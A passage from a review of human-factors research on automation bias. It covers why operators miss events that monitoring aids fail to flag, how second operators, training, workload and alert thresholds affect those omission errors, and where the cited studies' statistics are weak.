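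In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, observers rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were for an accident. They also judged whether the driver would have been aware of the situation and able to take control. According to the paper's full title, people blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

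In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged who was responsible when an AI system or a robot did something wrong. They considered the supervisor of a supervised system more aware of its actions, more responsible and more deserving of punishment than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. Observers seem to assume that a person given the job of supervising was watching.

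Neither study measured whether blame makes people check more. Both suggest that people are often blamed for what would count here as system failures, which checking could not have prevented. People who expect blame whether or not they check have less reason to check than people who expect to be asked only about events that were visible on a screen.

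## A second person, training and reminders to check

An employer who doubts that accountability will keep people checking can put a second person at the screens, teach people about the errors, or have the aid remind them to check. Skitka tested all three in another experiment with the flight task, and none clearly reduced omission errors.

### Three measures in one experiment

Skitka split 144 students into 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. Each crew completed four simulated flights with the monitoring aid, which failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. The students again knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

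In the two-person crews, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. Both students were responsible for watching for events, but the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

The crews received one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they had to. A third group was also required to check every directive, and learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them, for example by watching the gauges even when the aid was silent. For half of the students, the aid added the word "Verify" to each directive.

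Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%), and about half missed at least one. Crew size, training and the prompt made no significant difference. The journal version of the experiment, Skitka's *Automation bias and errors* (2000), also reports that teams and people working alone were equally likely to make omission errors.

Training did affect commission errors. Students who learned about both kinds of error followed 2.59 of the six wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 after the normal training and 3.31 among those who learned only that they must verify. The second person and the prompt again made no difference.

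The effect of training is probably weaker than Skitka's statistical test suggests. She reported an F of 12.80, but if 32 crews received each kind of training, her averages and standard deviations give an F of about 3.8. That is still significant, but the gap between 2.59 and 3.31, which she reported as significant, probably isn't.

### A reminder that comes with the alert

The "Verify" prompt had almost no chance of reducing omission errors, because it appeared only with a directive, and the aid gave no directive when it missed an event. At most, the prompt might have helped indirectly by reminding students that the aid made mistakes. Telling students that they must verify directives has the same weakness, since a student can check every directive and still never look at the gauges between directives.

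Reminders aimed at omission errors would have to appear while the aid was silent, and nearly all the checks they prompted would find nothing. In the earlier example of 10,000 one-minute intervals, the aid misses two events a week. A reminder every ten minutes means about 1,000 checks a week. If each event is visible for one minute, it has a one in ten chance of coinciding with a check, so the operator would catch one missed event about every five weeks, after some 5,000 checks. Operators would be very unlikely to still be looking properly by then. Checks would catch more missed events if each event stayed visible for longer, which is a reason to keep recorded video on the screen for a while.

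### How much the null result rules out

Skitka's report to NASA doesn't give separate averages for the two crew sizes, so readers can't tell which did better or by how much, but they can work out what the experiment could detect.

With 48 crews of each size and a standard deviation of 1.81, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one error out of six. If two people watched independently, a crew would miss an event only when both missed it. The overall average of 31% would then mean that people alone missed about 43% of the unannounced events and two-person crews about 19%. The experiment would almost certainly have detected that difference of 1.5 errors. But if a second person had cut omission errors by a quarter, the experiment would have failed to detect it about 70% of the time.

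So the result is good evidence that the second student helped much less than an independent watcher would have, though the second student may still have helped somewhat. The multiplication problems may explain part of the shortfall. Another possible reason is that a co-pilot who noticed a needle in the red had to tell the pilot, who then had to press the button in time.

The evidence on training is weaker still. Teaching people about both omission and commission errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with normal training. If it had also cut omission errors by a third, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The finding that training reduces commission but not omission errors may therefore be partly due to chance.

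Skitka also mentions a parallel experiment at NASA Ames in which automation bias persisted among two-pilot crews. The experiment had no comparable group of pilots flying alone, so it does not show whether a second pilot reduces the errors.

### Why two people may miss nearly as much as one

If one operator misses 40% of the events that the aid misses, two operators would both miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4), provided their misses were independent. Engineers use the same reasoning when they install two pumps instead of one. Unlike pumps, however, two operators know about each other and trust the same software, so their misses may not be independent.

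If p is each person's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always miss the same events), then:

pair's miss rate = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Two operators who use the same aid have the same reasons to relax. Suppose half of the aid's misses come soon after it has visibly failed, when each operator overlooks 10% of them, and half come after a long run in which it seemed perfect, when each overlooks 70%. Each operator then overlooks 40% on average. Both overlook the same event 1% of the time in the first period and 49% in the second, or 25% overall. The correlation between their misses (ρ) is therefore 0.375, even though neither operator directly influences the other.

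People may also try less hard when somebody else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka had reason to expect this in her experiment. In an earlier study she cited, people watched a screen for brief flashes, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. But people often do simple, familiar tasks better when others are present, so she also had some reason to expect the opposite.

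Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments that measured loafing directly. Participants checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected the experimenter to evaluate only the team made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. The two partners together did no better than one person.

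The table applies that 25% to the operators in the example.

| | Each person misses | The pair misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, full effort | 40% | 16% |
| Shared lapses, full effort | 40% | 25% |
| Independent, each finds a quarter fewer events | 55% | 30% |
| Shared lapses, and each finds a quarter fewer events | 55% | 40% |

With both effects, two operators have the same omission rate as one, so the site pays for a second operator without reducing omissions. All the figures except the 25% are invented, but neither effect has to be extreme to produce this result.

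The remedies for the two effects differ. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, partners who expected individual feedback checked about as well as people working alone, and the pair then did better than one person. Individual accountability seems to have restored the effort that people lost when they worked with a partner. But it wouldn't necessarily stop two conscientious people from trusting the same aid at the same time. To prevent that, the second person could watch without seeing the aid's output, or two people could judge the same material separately, as radiologists sometimes do with mammograms.

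### Less effort, but perhaps some benefit

An earlier experiment from the same group shows the loss of effort in more detail. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people work on a simulated control room for a chemical plant. One task was to check an automated system's diagnoses of 144 reaction chambers by clicking to open two readings for each. Half of the participants worked in pairs. Partners sat side by side behind a partition and could not talk, but they knew that a chamber would count as checked if either of them checked it.

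On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 chambers, while people with a partner fully checked 85. The gap tended to widen during the 48 minutes, as those working alone checked slightly more and those with a partner slightly less.

Together, the two partners checked 125 chambers. Cymek and colleagues stressed that this was not significantly better than one person's 112, and concluded that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. But a second person may still help, since a pair left 19 chambers unchecked, about 40% fewer than the 32 left by one person. If half of the participants worked in pairs, there were only nine pairs, too few to establish a benefit of that size.

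Reduced effort can account for the whole shortfall. Two people checking independently would have covered about 137 chambers if each had checked as many as people working alone did, and about 119 if each had checked 85. The real pairs covered slightly more than 119, so there is no sign that partners tended to skip the same chambers. However, the automation never failed during the experiment, so the experiment measured checking and not omission errors, and there were no visible failures to make both partners wary at the same time.

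Adding still more people may make things worse. Cymek and colleagues cite Scott Sagan's 2004 analysis of security forces at nuclear sites. If each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews can do worse.

### Looking without seeing

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) found some evidence that people can look at the right place and still miss what is there, so counting checks may not measure what people notice.

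Researchers asked students to search 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and bad soldering. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student uncovered and for how long. Half the students worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects, and had to find any it had missed. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but five defects in the last 80 pictures were unmarked.

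The 42 students whose results the researchers analysed uncovered about 90% of the boards' surface, and the two groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched or the time they took. But students working with the robot found on average 3.30 of the five unmarked defects, an omission rate of 34%, while those working alone found 4.23 of the same five, a rate of 15%. The researchers suggest that students with the robot kept moving the mouse as usual but paid less attention to what it uncovered.

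The finding needs repeating. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. It's also unclear whether the effect was social loafing. Students working alone had been finding real defects, whereas those with the robot had searched 240 pictures with no defects left to find. The students with the robot might have lost concentration just as easily if the marks had come from software without a robot.

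If the finding holds, a supervisor can't tell from a log of which cameras an operator opened whether the operator took in the pictures. A rule requiring a set number of checks per hour might lead operators to look in the same way these students did.

### Training in which the aid fails

All the trainees in Skitka's experiment heard that the aid could miss events. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing such misses works better than hearing about them in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008).

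Experimenters trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to supervise a simulated spacecraft life support system. An aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The experimenters warned everyone that it could fail. During training, the aid worked perfectly for one group but missed two of the ten faults for the other. After each 20-minute session, the experimenter told students in that second group how well they had detected the faults.

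The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid announced the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it.

This effect is much larger than any in Skitka's experiment, but it comes from very few people. The percentages fit 2 of 11 students failing to catch the aid's miss in the group that had experienced misses, and 8 of 10 and then 2 of 9 in a comparison group that should have had twelve members. If the two students unaccounted for at the first miss had both caught it, 67% of the comparison group would still have failed to, compared with 18% of the group that had experienced misses.

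By the second miss, students in the comparison group had caught up with the trained students, so the training moved the first failure to a time when it did no harm. This matters most where failures are rare and serious, as at a nuclear site, where an operator may never get a second one to learn from.

Experiencing misses made students look up more information while the aid was silent (19 requests a minute, against 14), but it did not make them check the aid's diagnoses more. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% followed it, with little difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check more while the aid was silent. A trainer who wants fewer omission errors therefore has to stage misses, because false alarms or bad advice probably won't have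 the same effect.

It is less clear how the training worked. Students who caught the first miss had not looked up significantly more information beforehand than those who did not. With so few students, the lack of a significant difference could easily be chance, but the two groups may also have differed in how attentively they looked, as the circuit-board inspectors seem to have done.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote two years later, nevertheless concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is compatible with the experiment's results if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 18% of the students with the better training still missed each fault. A fall from 80% to 18% would still be useful if it lasted, but the students took the test in the same session as the training, so the experiment can't show whether the effect survives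 a month of faultless alerts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later, and suggests giving users accurate expectations and making them think slowly and deliberately. That fits the spacecraft experiment and implies that the usual introduction to an aid, a demonstration in which everything works, may be a poor one.

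The benefits of training may also be limited to one kind of error. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, military cadets followed wrong advice from an AI system in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public, but they were at least as reluctant to follow correct advice. The researchers suggested that future experiments also test whether people notice problems that a system fails to mention.

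## Workload: watching an automated system while doing other tasks

Most people in the experiments described so far had other tasks besides watching for events. Skitka's participants had to track a target, and her co-pilots also had to solve 75 multiplication problems. If people overlook events because they are too busy, an employer could reduce omission errors by giving them less to do.

The term "workload" often covers conditions that affect omission errors differently. An operator may have several tasks at once, too little time for one task, or a task in which every check is laborious. An operator may also have almost nothing to do for hours, which causes its own problems.

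### Four gauges and two other tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiments on doing several tasks at once, two experiments with 40 people in total. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), gives more detail on what appears to be the larger experiment, which had 24 people.

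Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Meanwhile, software monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a malfunction shifted a needle away from the middle of its gauge. Usually the software turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to notice the needle and press a key.

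This automation did more than Skitka's aid, which only told people what to do. As long as it worked, participants played no part in handling the gauges. When it missed an event, a green light marked "OK" stayed on throughout, which was more misleading than silence.

For half of the participants, the software's reliability never changed. It caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes (87.5%) or 9 of them (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected that people whose software had constant reliability would form an opinion of it early and then stop looking for malfunctions themselves.

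In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the software's misses they caught. In every later ten-minute block, the constant-reliability group caught significantly fewer. After 40 minutes, participants with alternating reliability were catching more than 80%, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without changing the task, so it missed everything. The constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

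Whether the constant reliability was high or low made no significant difference. This is weak evidence, since each level probably had only six participants.

The instructions may explain some of the misses. During practice, when participants monitored the gauges themselves, the researchers asked them to give all three tasks equal attention. Before the experiment, they told participants that software would now monitor the gauges, so they should focus on the tracking and the fuel, but still catch whatever the software missed. Participants who rarely looked at the gauges were therefore partly following instructions. But everyone received the same instructions, so they can't explain why constant reliability led to more misses than alternating reliability.

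### When the gauges were the only task

In the other experiment, presumably with the remaining 16 participants, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the tracking and fuel tasks. People who only had to watch the gauges caught the software's misses very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the software's reliability was constant or alternating.

The other tasks alone did not cause the misses. During practice, participants did all three tasks by hand and still detected most of the malfunctions. The omission rate was high only when they had other tasks and could also leave the gauges to software. This is the main reason to think that omission errors come from competition for attention.

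Another experiment in the 1992 report supports the idea that tasks compete. Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor the gauges by hand while software took over either the tracking or the fuel task for ten minutes at a time. People responded to malfunctions significantly faster when they had one task fewer. They also detected more malfunctions, but this gain narrowly missed statistical significance and faded with practice.

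However, the experiments did not find that people who watched the gauges better did worse at their other tasks, as they should have if the tasks shared a fixed supply of attention. In the main experiment, participants whose software alternated in reliability caught far more of its misses, yet their tracking and fuel management were not significantly worse. In Skitka's study, participants with an automated aid missed more events than those without one, but tracked no better. The groups were small enough that a modest decline could have gone undetected, but it seems likely that people had attention to spare and didn't use it on the gauges. If so, the other tasks matter because they give people somewhere else to look.

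### From competing tasks to omission errors

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, traces complacency to this competition between manual and automated tasks. A participant who neglects the tracking sees the target drift away within seconds, but one who neglects the gauges usually sees no consequence, because the software handles nearly everything. Attention therefore keeps returning to the manual tasks. The participant looks at the gauges less often and may also take in less from each look. When the software misses a malfunction, the participant may miss it too, either by not looking in time or by looking without registering what the needle showed.

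A simple model puts these two possibilities together. If looks come at random moments, n is the average number of looks during the time an event is visible, and q is the chance that a look registers the event, then:

omission rate = e^(−n × q)

Suppose that a needle stays in the red for ten seconds and every look registers what it shows (q = 1).

| Average time between looks | Looks per event (n) | Omission rate |
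|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2 | 14% |
| 10 seconds | 1 | 37% |
| 20 seconds | 0.5 | 61% |

Someone who looks every five seconds but has only a 50% chance of noticing an event at each look misses 37% of events, the same share as someone who looks every ten seconds and always notices. We therefore can't tell from the omission rate alone whether people look too rarely or too carelessly.

Under the model, the unaided group's 3% miss rate in Skitka's flight task corresponds to about 3.5 effective looks per event, and the aided group's 41% to about 0.9. Having the aid would then have reduced people's effective looks by roughly three quarters. This estimate treats everyone in a group as alike, which they were not, but it gives some idea of how far attention had to fall.

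According to the review, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. This makes sense if the problem is where people look, because practice improves their tracking, but after hours of practice with software that rarely fails, they also learn that it is safe to look away from the gauges. The review describes the outcome as a changing mix of personal, situational and automation-related influences, so the same workload may produce different omission rates in different people.

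### Not looking, and looking without seeing

To separate the two kinds of failure, researchers need a record of where people looked, which an eye tracker provides. A log of which information people opened, and for how long, is a coarser alternative. The software in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment kept such a log, and *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) uses it to examine how often the medical students consulted the built-in drug reference.

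Having the software made the students check less. When they opened the reference at all, they spent 34% of their time reading it if the software did no checking, 18% if it warned them correctly, and 27% if it missed the unsafe drug and warned about a safe one. They were also significantly less likely to look up the unsafe drug when the software missed it than when the software did no checking.

Of the students who opened the right entry, 35% still prescribed the unsafe drug when the software did no checking, and 46% did when the software had missed it. Students who made omission errors spent 25% of their time reading the reference, compared with 28% for those who didn't, so some of them may have read too quickly.

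By a rough estimate, most omission errors came from students who never opened the unsafe drug's entry. Excluding patients for whom the researchers interrupted the students, only 23% of students caught the drug when the software missed it. Since 54% of those who opened the entry caught the drug, at most about 42% can have opened the entry. Even at that maximum, students who opened the entry but missed the danger would account for only a quarter of the omission errors.

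The software's misses raised the omission rate by 30 percentage points, from 47% to 77%. By the same calculation, at most five of those points came from students who opened the entry but got less out of it than before. This assumes that similar students opened the entry in both cases, but those who still checked when they had the software may have been more careful.

The result was different in the circuit-board experiment, where students uncovered as much of each board as people working alone but still missed more defects. The tasks probably explain the difference. Many of the medical students skipped the reference altogether, whereas the circuit-board students had to move the mouse over a board to do their job, so they could save effort only by paying less attention.

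### When every check takes work

Students in the prescribing experiment missed 78% of the unsafe drugs that the software failed to flag, even though they dealt with one patient's drugs at a time and had no second task. This contradicts the gauge experiments, which suggest that a person with nothing else to do will catch the software's misses.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and found that automation bias also occurs when people do a single task, although most researchers had assumed it required several at once. These single tasks typically involved making a diagnosis when the automation was complicated to check. People were less likely to show the bias when monitoring was their only task.

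The difference between the gauges and the drugs fits this pattern. Participants could check a gauge at a glance, so having no other task was enough to keep the omission rate low. To check a drug, they had to open its entry, read it, and compare it with the patient's conditions, allergies and other drugs. In the model, checks that take more work reduce n even when there is no other task. They probably also reduce q, because a person has to combine several facts to recognise the problem.

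Still, the evidence that the effort of checking matters comes largely from comparing different experiments, whose participants, aids and events also differed. Lyell and Coiera described the literature as fragmented and noted that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. A better test would give all participants the same events and randomly vary how much work each check takes.

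Lyell and colleagues came close to testing the effect of workload in their prescribing experiment, where they gave students either three drugs and a short history or eight drugs and a longer one. Students missed 79% of the unflagged unsafe drugs on the short lists and 75% on the long ones, which was not a significant difference. But the longer lists only required more checks. Each check was no harder, since every drug still had its own entry in the same reference.

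The students seem to have spent less time reading about each drug when the list was longer. Multiplying the typical time per patient by the share spent in the reference gives roughly 55 seconds of reading for three drugs and 63 seconds for eight, or about 18 and 8 seconds per drug. Yet they were about as likely to open the entry for the unsafe drug on the long lists as on the short ones, perhaps because they picked out the drugs that already looked suspicious.

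Interruptions had no clear effect either. While students were reading the reference, the software sometimes interrupted them with a dose calculation that required remembering three pieces of information. Students missed 79% of the unflagged unsafe drugs whether or not they were interrupted. However, one interruption per patient is a mild test compared with working conditions in a hospital ward or a busy control room.

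Lyell and Coiera suggested limiting automation bias by reducing cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. However, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* summarises a later analysis of the prescribing experiment, which found that students who made omission errors experienced significantly lower cognitive load than those who made none.

The two findings are compatible if low workload results from not checking. People may skip checks that are demanding, which then reduces their workload. In Skitka's flight task, by contrast, the aid did not reduce perceived workload. Her participants rated a whole session, most of which they spent tracking the target, so skipping a few glances at the gauges may have reduced their workload too little for them to notice. Employers therefore can't tell how well operators are checking by asking them how hard they are working.

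### Too little time

A deadline could raise the omission rate by leaving no time to check, especially when checks are slow. Ten seconds is enough for a pilot to glance at a gauge, but not for a doctor to read about a drug before prescribing it.

Experiments on time pressure have given mixed results, and many of them concern wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from an AI system. Each time, they judged half of the images under a time limit.

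In about 7% of cases, experts who had been right on their own changed to a wrong answer because of the AI. Time pressure did not make these changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Without a time limit, the AI's number influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier judgement did, so an expert who had said 40% and saw the AI suggest 60% would typically end up near 50%. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, though the expert's own judgement still counted for slightly more.

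The finding about frequency is less firm than it sounds. The 28 experts each assessed ten images per condition, giving 280 estimates with a time limit and 280 without. If the 7% refers to all of these estimates, each condition had only about 20 such errors, and the experiment would have been unlikely to detect a change much smaller than a doubling in their frequency.

The AI also improved the experts' overall performance and reduced the harm that time pressure caused when they worked alone. People may therefore rely most on an aid in the conditions where it helps them most. But the experiment provides little evidence about omission errors, because the AI gave an estimate for every image.

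Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less. A possible reason for the difference is that consulting an aid also takes time. Someone in a hurry may trust the aid without checking its output, which should increase omission errors, or may rely on their own first impression without consulting the aid, which should not. An aid that monitors in the background and gives an alert only when it detects something takes no time to consult between alerts, so time pressure seems more likely to raise the omission rate than to lower it with this kind of aid.

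### Too little to do

Removing an operator's other tasks frees up attention, but the remaining job can be so dull that the operator's attention lapses anyway. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber and colleagues, 2019) describes military drone missions as often monotonous, leaving operators tired, bored and easily distracted. It also discusses the vigilance decrement, a decline in how well people detect signals the longer they keep watch. It describes the view of psychologist Joel Warm and his colleagues that automation makes this decline more likely, however well designers lay out the screens, because people end up watching a system they used to control.

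One experiment that Wohleber and colleagues cite found such a decline within about 32 minutes, in a simulated search for targets. People increasingly missed threat warnings, so the finding concerns flagged events rather than omission errors. But people who had become too bored to notice a warning were probably not searching carefully for events without one.

This seems to conflict with the gauge experiment, in which people with only one task did very well, but that task was not especially quiet. In the three-task version, a malfunction occurred every 37 seconds on average, and the software missed at least two in every ten minutes. If the single-task version followed a similar schedule, participants never had to wait long for something to do. The result doesn't show how they would have performed after six uneventful hours.

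An employer who relieves a night operator of paperwork so that they can concentrate on the screens may remove a distraction but make the operator less alert, which can also lead to omission errors. Leaving the operator some other work might keep them alert, but it could also draw their attention away from the screens when the software misses an event.

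## How the aid's reliability changes the omission rate

An aid that misses fewer events leaves fewer for a person to overlook, but it may also make the person more likely to overlook each one it does miss. A better aid reduces the number of events that both miss only if the first effect is larger.

"Reliability" can mean how few events the aid misses, how few false alarms it raises, or how steady its performance is. Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors with automation whose accuracy stayed constant than with automation whose accuracy varied. That finding is about steadiness, but *What is Human in Judgment?* cites it and then suggests that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. In the gauge experiment described earlier, steady software led to a high omission rate whether it caught most of the malfunctions or little more than half.

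### The alert threshold

Many aids score how closely each signal resembles an event and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, treat the threshold as separate from the aid's reliability because it shifts the balance between misses and false alarms. A lower threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms.

In the earlier example of 10,000 one-minute intervals, the aid flagged eight of the ten events and raised 90 false alarms. If the aid's scores for events and non-events follow bell curves of equal width, signal detection theory predicts its hits and false alarms at other thresholds.

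| Threshold | Events flagged | Events missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 5 | about 7 | 42% |
| Original | 8 | 2 | 90 | 8% |
| Low | 9 | 1 | about 270 | 3% |
| Very low | 9.9 | 0.1 | about 1,900 | 0.5% |

Flagging nine events in ten instead of eight triples the number of false alarms, and flagging nearly all ten multiplies that number by seven. Only a better sensor or better software can reduce both misses and false alarms at once. Until then, the best threshold depends partly on how people react to each kind of error.

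### How people react to misses and false alarms

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies that false alarms should make people slower to act on alerts (less compliance), while misses should make them look around more when the aid is silent (less reliance). Designers could treat false alarms and misses as separate problems if these were their only effects.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report they published as a journal paper the following year. Each student tracked a target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The student had to press a key if the gauge's needle left a safe range, which changed every 30 seconds. The needle left the range in 40 of the 80 trials.

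One group of students had no aid, and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid missed 32 of the 40 failures but never raised a false alarm. The last group's aid flagged every failure but also raised a false alarm in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials. The researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to misses | Aid prone to false alarms |
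|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error before any failure or alert | 131 | 98 | 182 | 243 |
| Average time to respond to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 0.88 s | 1.91 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (0 is guessing) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.61 | 2.04 |

The technical report gives the first two tracking errors the other way round, but it also describes tracking as better with the perfect aid, so it appears to have swapped them.

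Students whose aid was prone to misses overlooked 5% of the failures it missed. The unaided students' score of 3.03 corresponds to overlooking about 6%, assuming they were as likely to miss a failure as to report one that wasn't there. So there is no sign that this aid caused omission errors. When an aid misses four events in five, people seem to watch almost as they would without it.

Students whose aid missed some failures tracked less well, and they wrongly reported a failure in 18% of the trials in which the aid correctly gave no alert, compared with 7% for students with the perfect aid. Those with the imperfect aid still trusted its alerts, and responded to correctly flagged failures as quickly as the other students did. As predicted, misses therefore reduced reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alert) but not compliance (responding when there is one).

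False alarms affected both how students responded to alerts and what they did when the aid was silent. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a correct alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid, and they accepted about a third of the false alarms. Their aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Yet their tracking during silence was significantly worse than that of students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge.

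Eye movements are consistent with this. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked while they flew a simulated drone with similar aids. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew people's attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

One explanation is that a false alarm is obvious at once, whereas a person may never learn of a miss. People who keep noticing false alarms may decide that the aid is bad, without asking which kind of mistake it makes. Another explanation is that they look at the gauge early so that they can judge the next alert faster, but these students were slower to judge alerts.

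If false alarms make people watch while the aid is silent, they might also reduce omission errors. The experiment couldn't test this, because the aid that raised false alarms missed nothing. Even if they did, they would cause too many other errors to be a good remedy. Judging by the response rates, students with that aid got about 15 of the 80 trials wrong, compared with 9 for the aid prone to misses and 4 for the perfect one.

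The experiment doesn't settle which kind of error is worse, because each group had only seven or eight students whose results counted. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* supports a lower threshold. It found that alerts prone to misses hurt performance and that a setting with four false alarms for every miss improved it. The two results are less contradictory than they look, since four false alarms per miss is very different from 32 false alarms and no misses. Neither ratio is close to what happens when events are rare, as in the 10,000-minute example, where the original threshold already gives 45 false alarms for every miss.

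### The 70% break-even

The field's best-known rule of thumb comes from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis, *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, which pooled experiments comparing people who used an imperfect aid with people who worked without one. On average, the aid helped if its reliability was above about 70%. Below that, people tended to do worse than with no aid.

The break-even figure measures overall performance, so it is a poor guide to omission errors. Skitka's flight aid was right for 88% of events, well above the break-even, and it improved people's overall scores. Yet people using it missed far more of the events it failed to announce than people working without it.

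A single reliability figure also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. Both imperfect aids in the hard-to-read gauge experiment were 60% reliable, but only students using the aid prone to false alarms were significantly worse at detecting failures than unaided students.

The figure is even less useful when events are rare. Over 10,000 intervals with ten events, the aid is right 99.1% of the time with the original threshold. With the low threshold, it catches one more event but is right only 97.3% of the time. An unplugged aid would miss all ten events and still be right 99.9% of the time, because it never raises a false alarm. To fall below 70%, an aid would have to raise around 3,000 false alarms a week. A buyer should therefore ask for the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, and ignore any claim that an aid is safe because it is "more than 70% reliable".

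### Why a better aid can raise the omission rate

When people see an aid miss an event, they are reminded to check for themselves. A more reliable aid misses fewer events, and when it gives no alert, there is more often nothing to find. People therefore learn from experience to check less, and it is reasonable for them to do so.

Across three experiments already described, people were more likely to overlook an aid's misses when the aid was more reliable. When the aid missed 80% of failures, people overlooked 5% of the failures it missed. When Skitka's aid missed about 6% of events, people overlooked 41% of the events it missed. In Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft simulation, 80% of the students who had never seen the aid fail overlooked its first miss. But these experiments used different tasks and gave people different amounts of time to notice an event, so reliability may explain only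 part of the difference.

Experiments that vary reliability within one task provide better evidence, and they have often found that people catch a smaller share of the automation's failures when it fails less often. The gauge experiment is an exception, though its groups were very small.

Much of this research used automation that failed more often than many employers would accept. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reported two studies in which the automation's reliability was closer to that of the aids people rely on. Participants controlled a flight task by hand while monitoring automation, and the studies examined the effects of the automation's reliability, the complexity of the monitoring, and people's experience and trust. People who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less well. Bailey's doctoral dissertation,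 *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), concluded that when systems are highly reliable, complex tasks and long experience may severely impair people's ability to notice unexpected states.

The omission rate for a nearly perfect aid is difficult to measure because the aid rarely fails. If an experimenter adds more failures, the aid is no longer nearly perfect. The experimenter can instead have the aid fail once for each participant, but this requires many participants. If the true omission rate is 70%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 80 people, and comparing two aids takes more. Bahner and colleagues' estimate of 80% came from ten participants.

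### The first failure

In the spacecraft simulation, the students caught the aid's second miss far more often than its first. Many users of a very reliable aid will never see a second miss, so the omission rate for such an aid may mostly reflect how often people overlook its first miss.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) examined how people weigh an aid's failures against its correct performance. They had 88 engineering students supervise a similar life support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All the students then received either five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

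After an early failure, trust fell sharply, and it took about twenty correct diagnoses to return to its starting level. This response can be reasonable, because a single failure of an aid that people expect to be good carries much more information than a single success. If someone expects an aid to fail about once in 21 uses, and it fails once and works twenty times, it has performed as they expected, and they should trust it as much as they did at the start.

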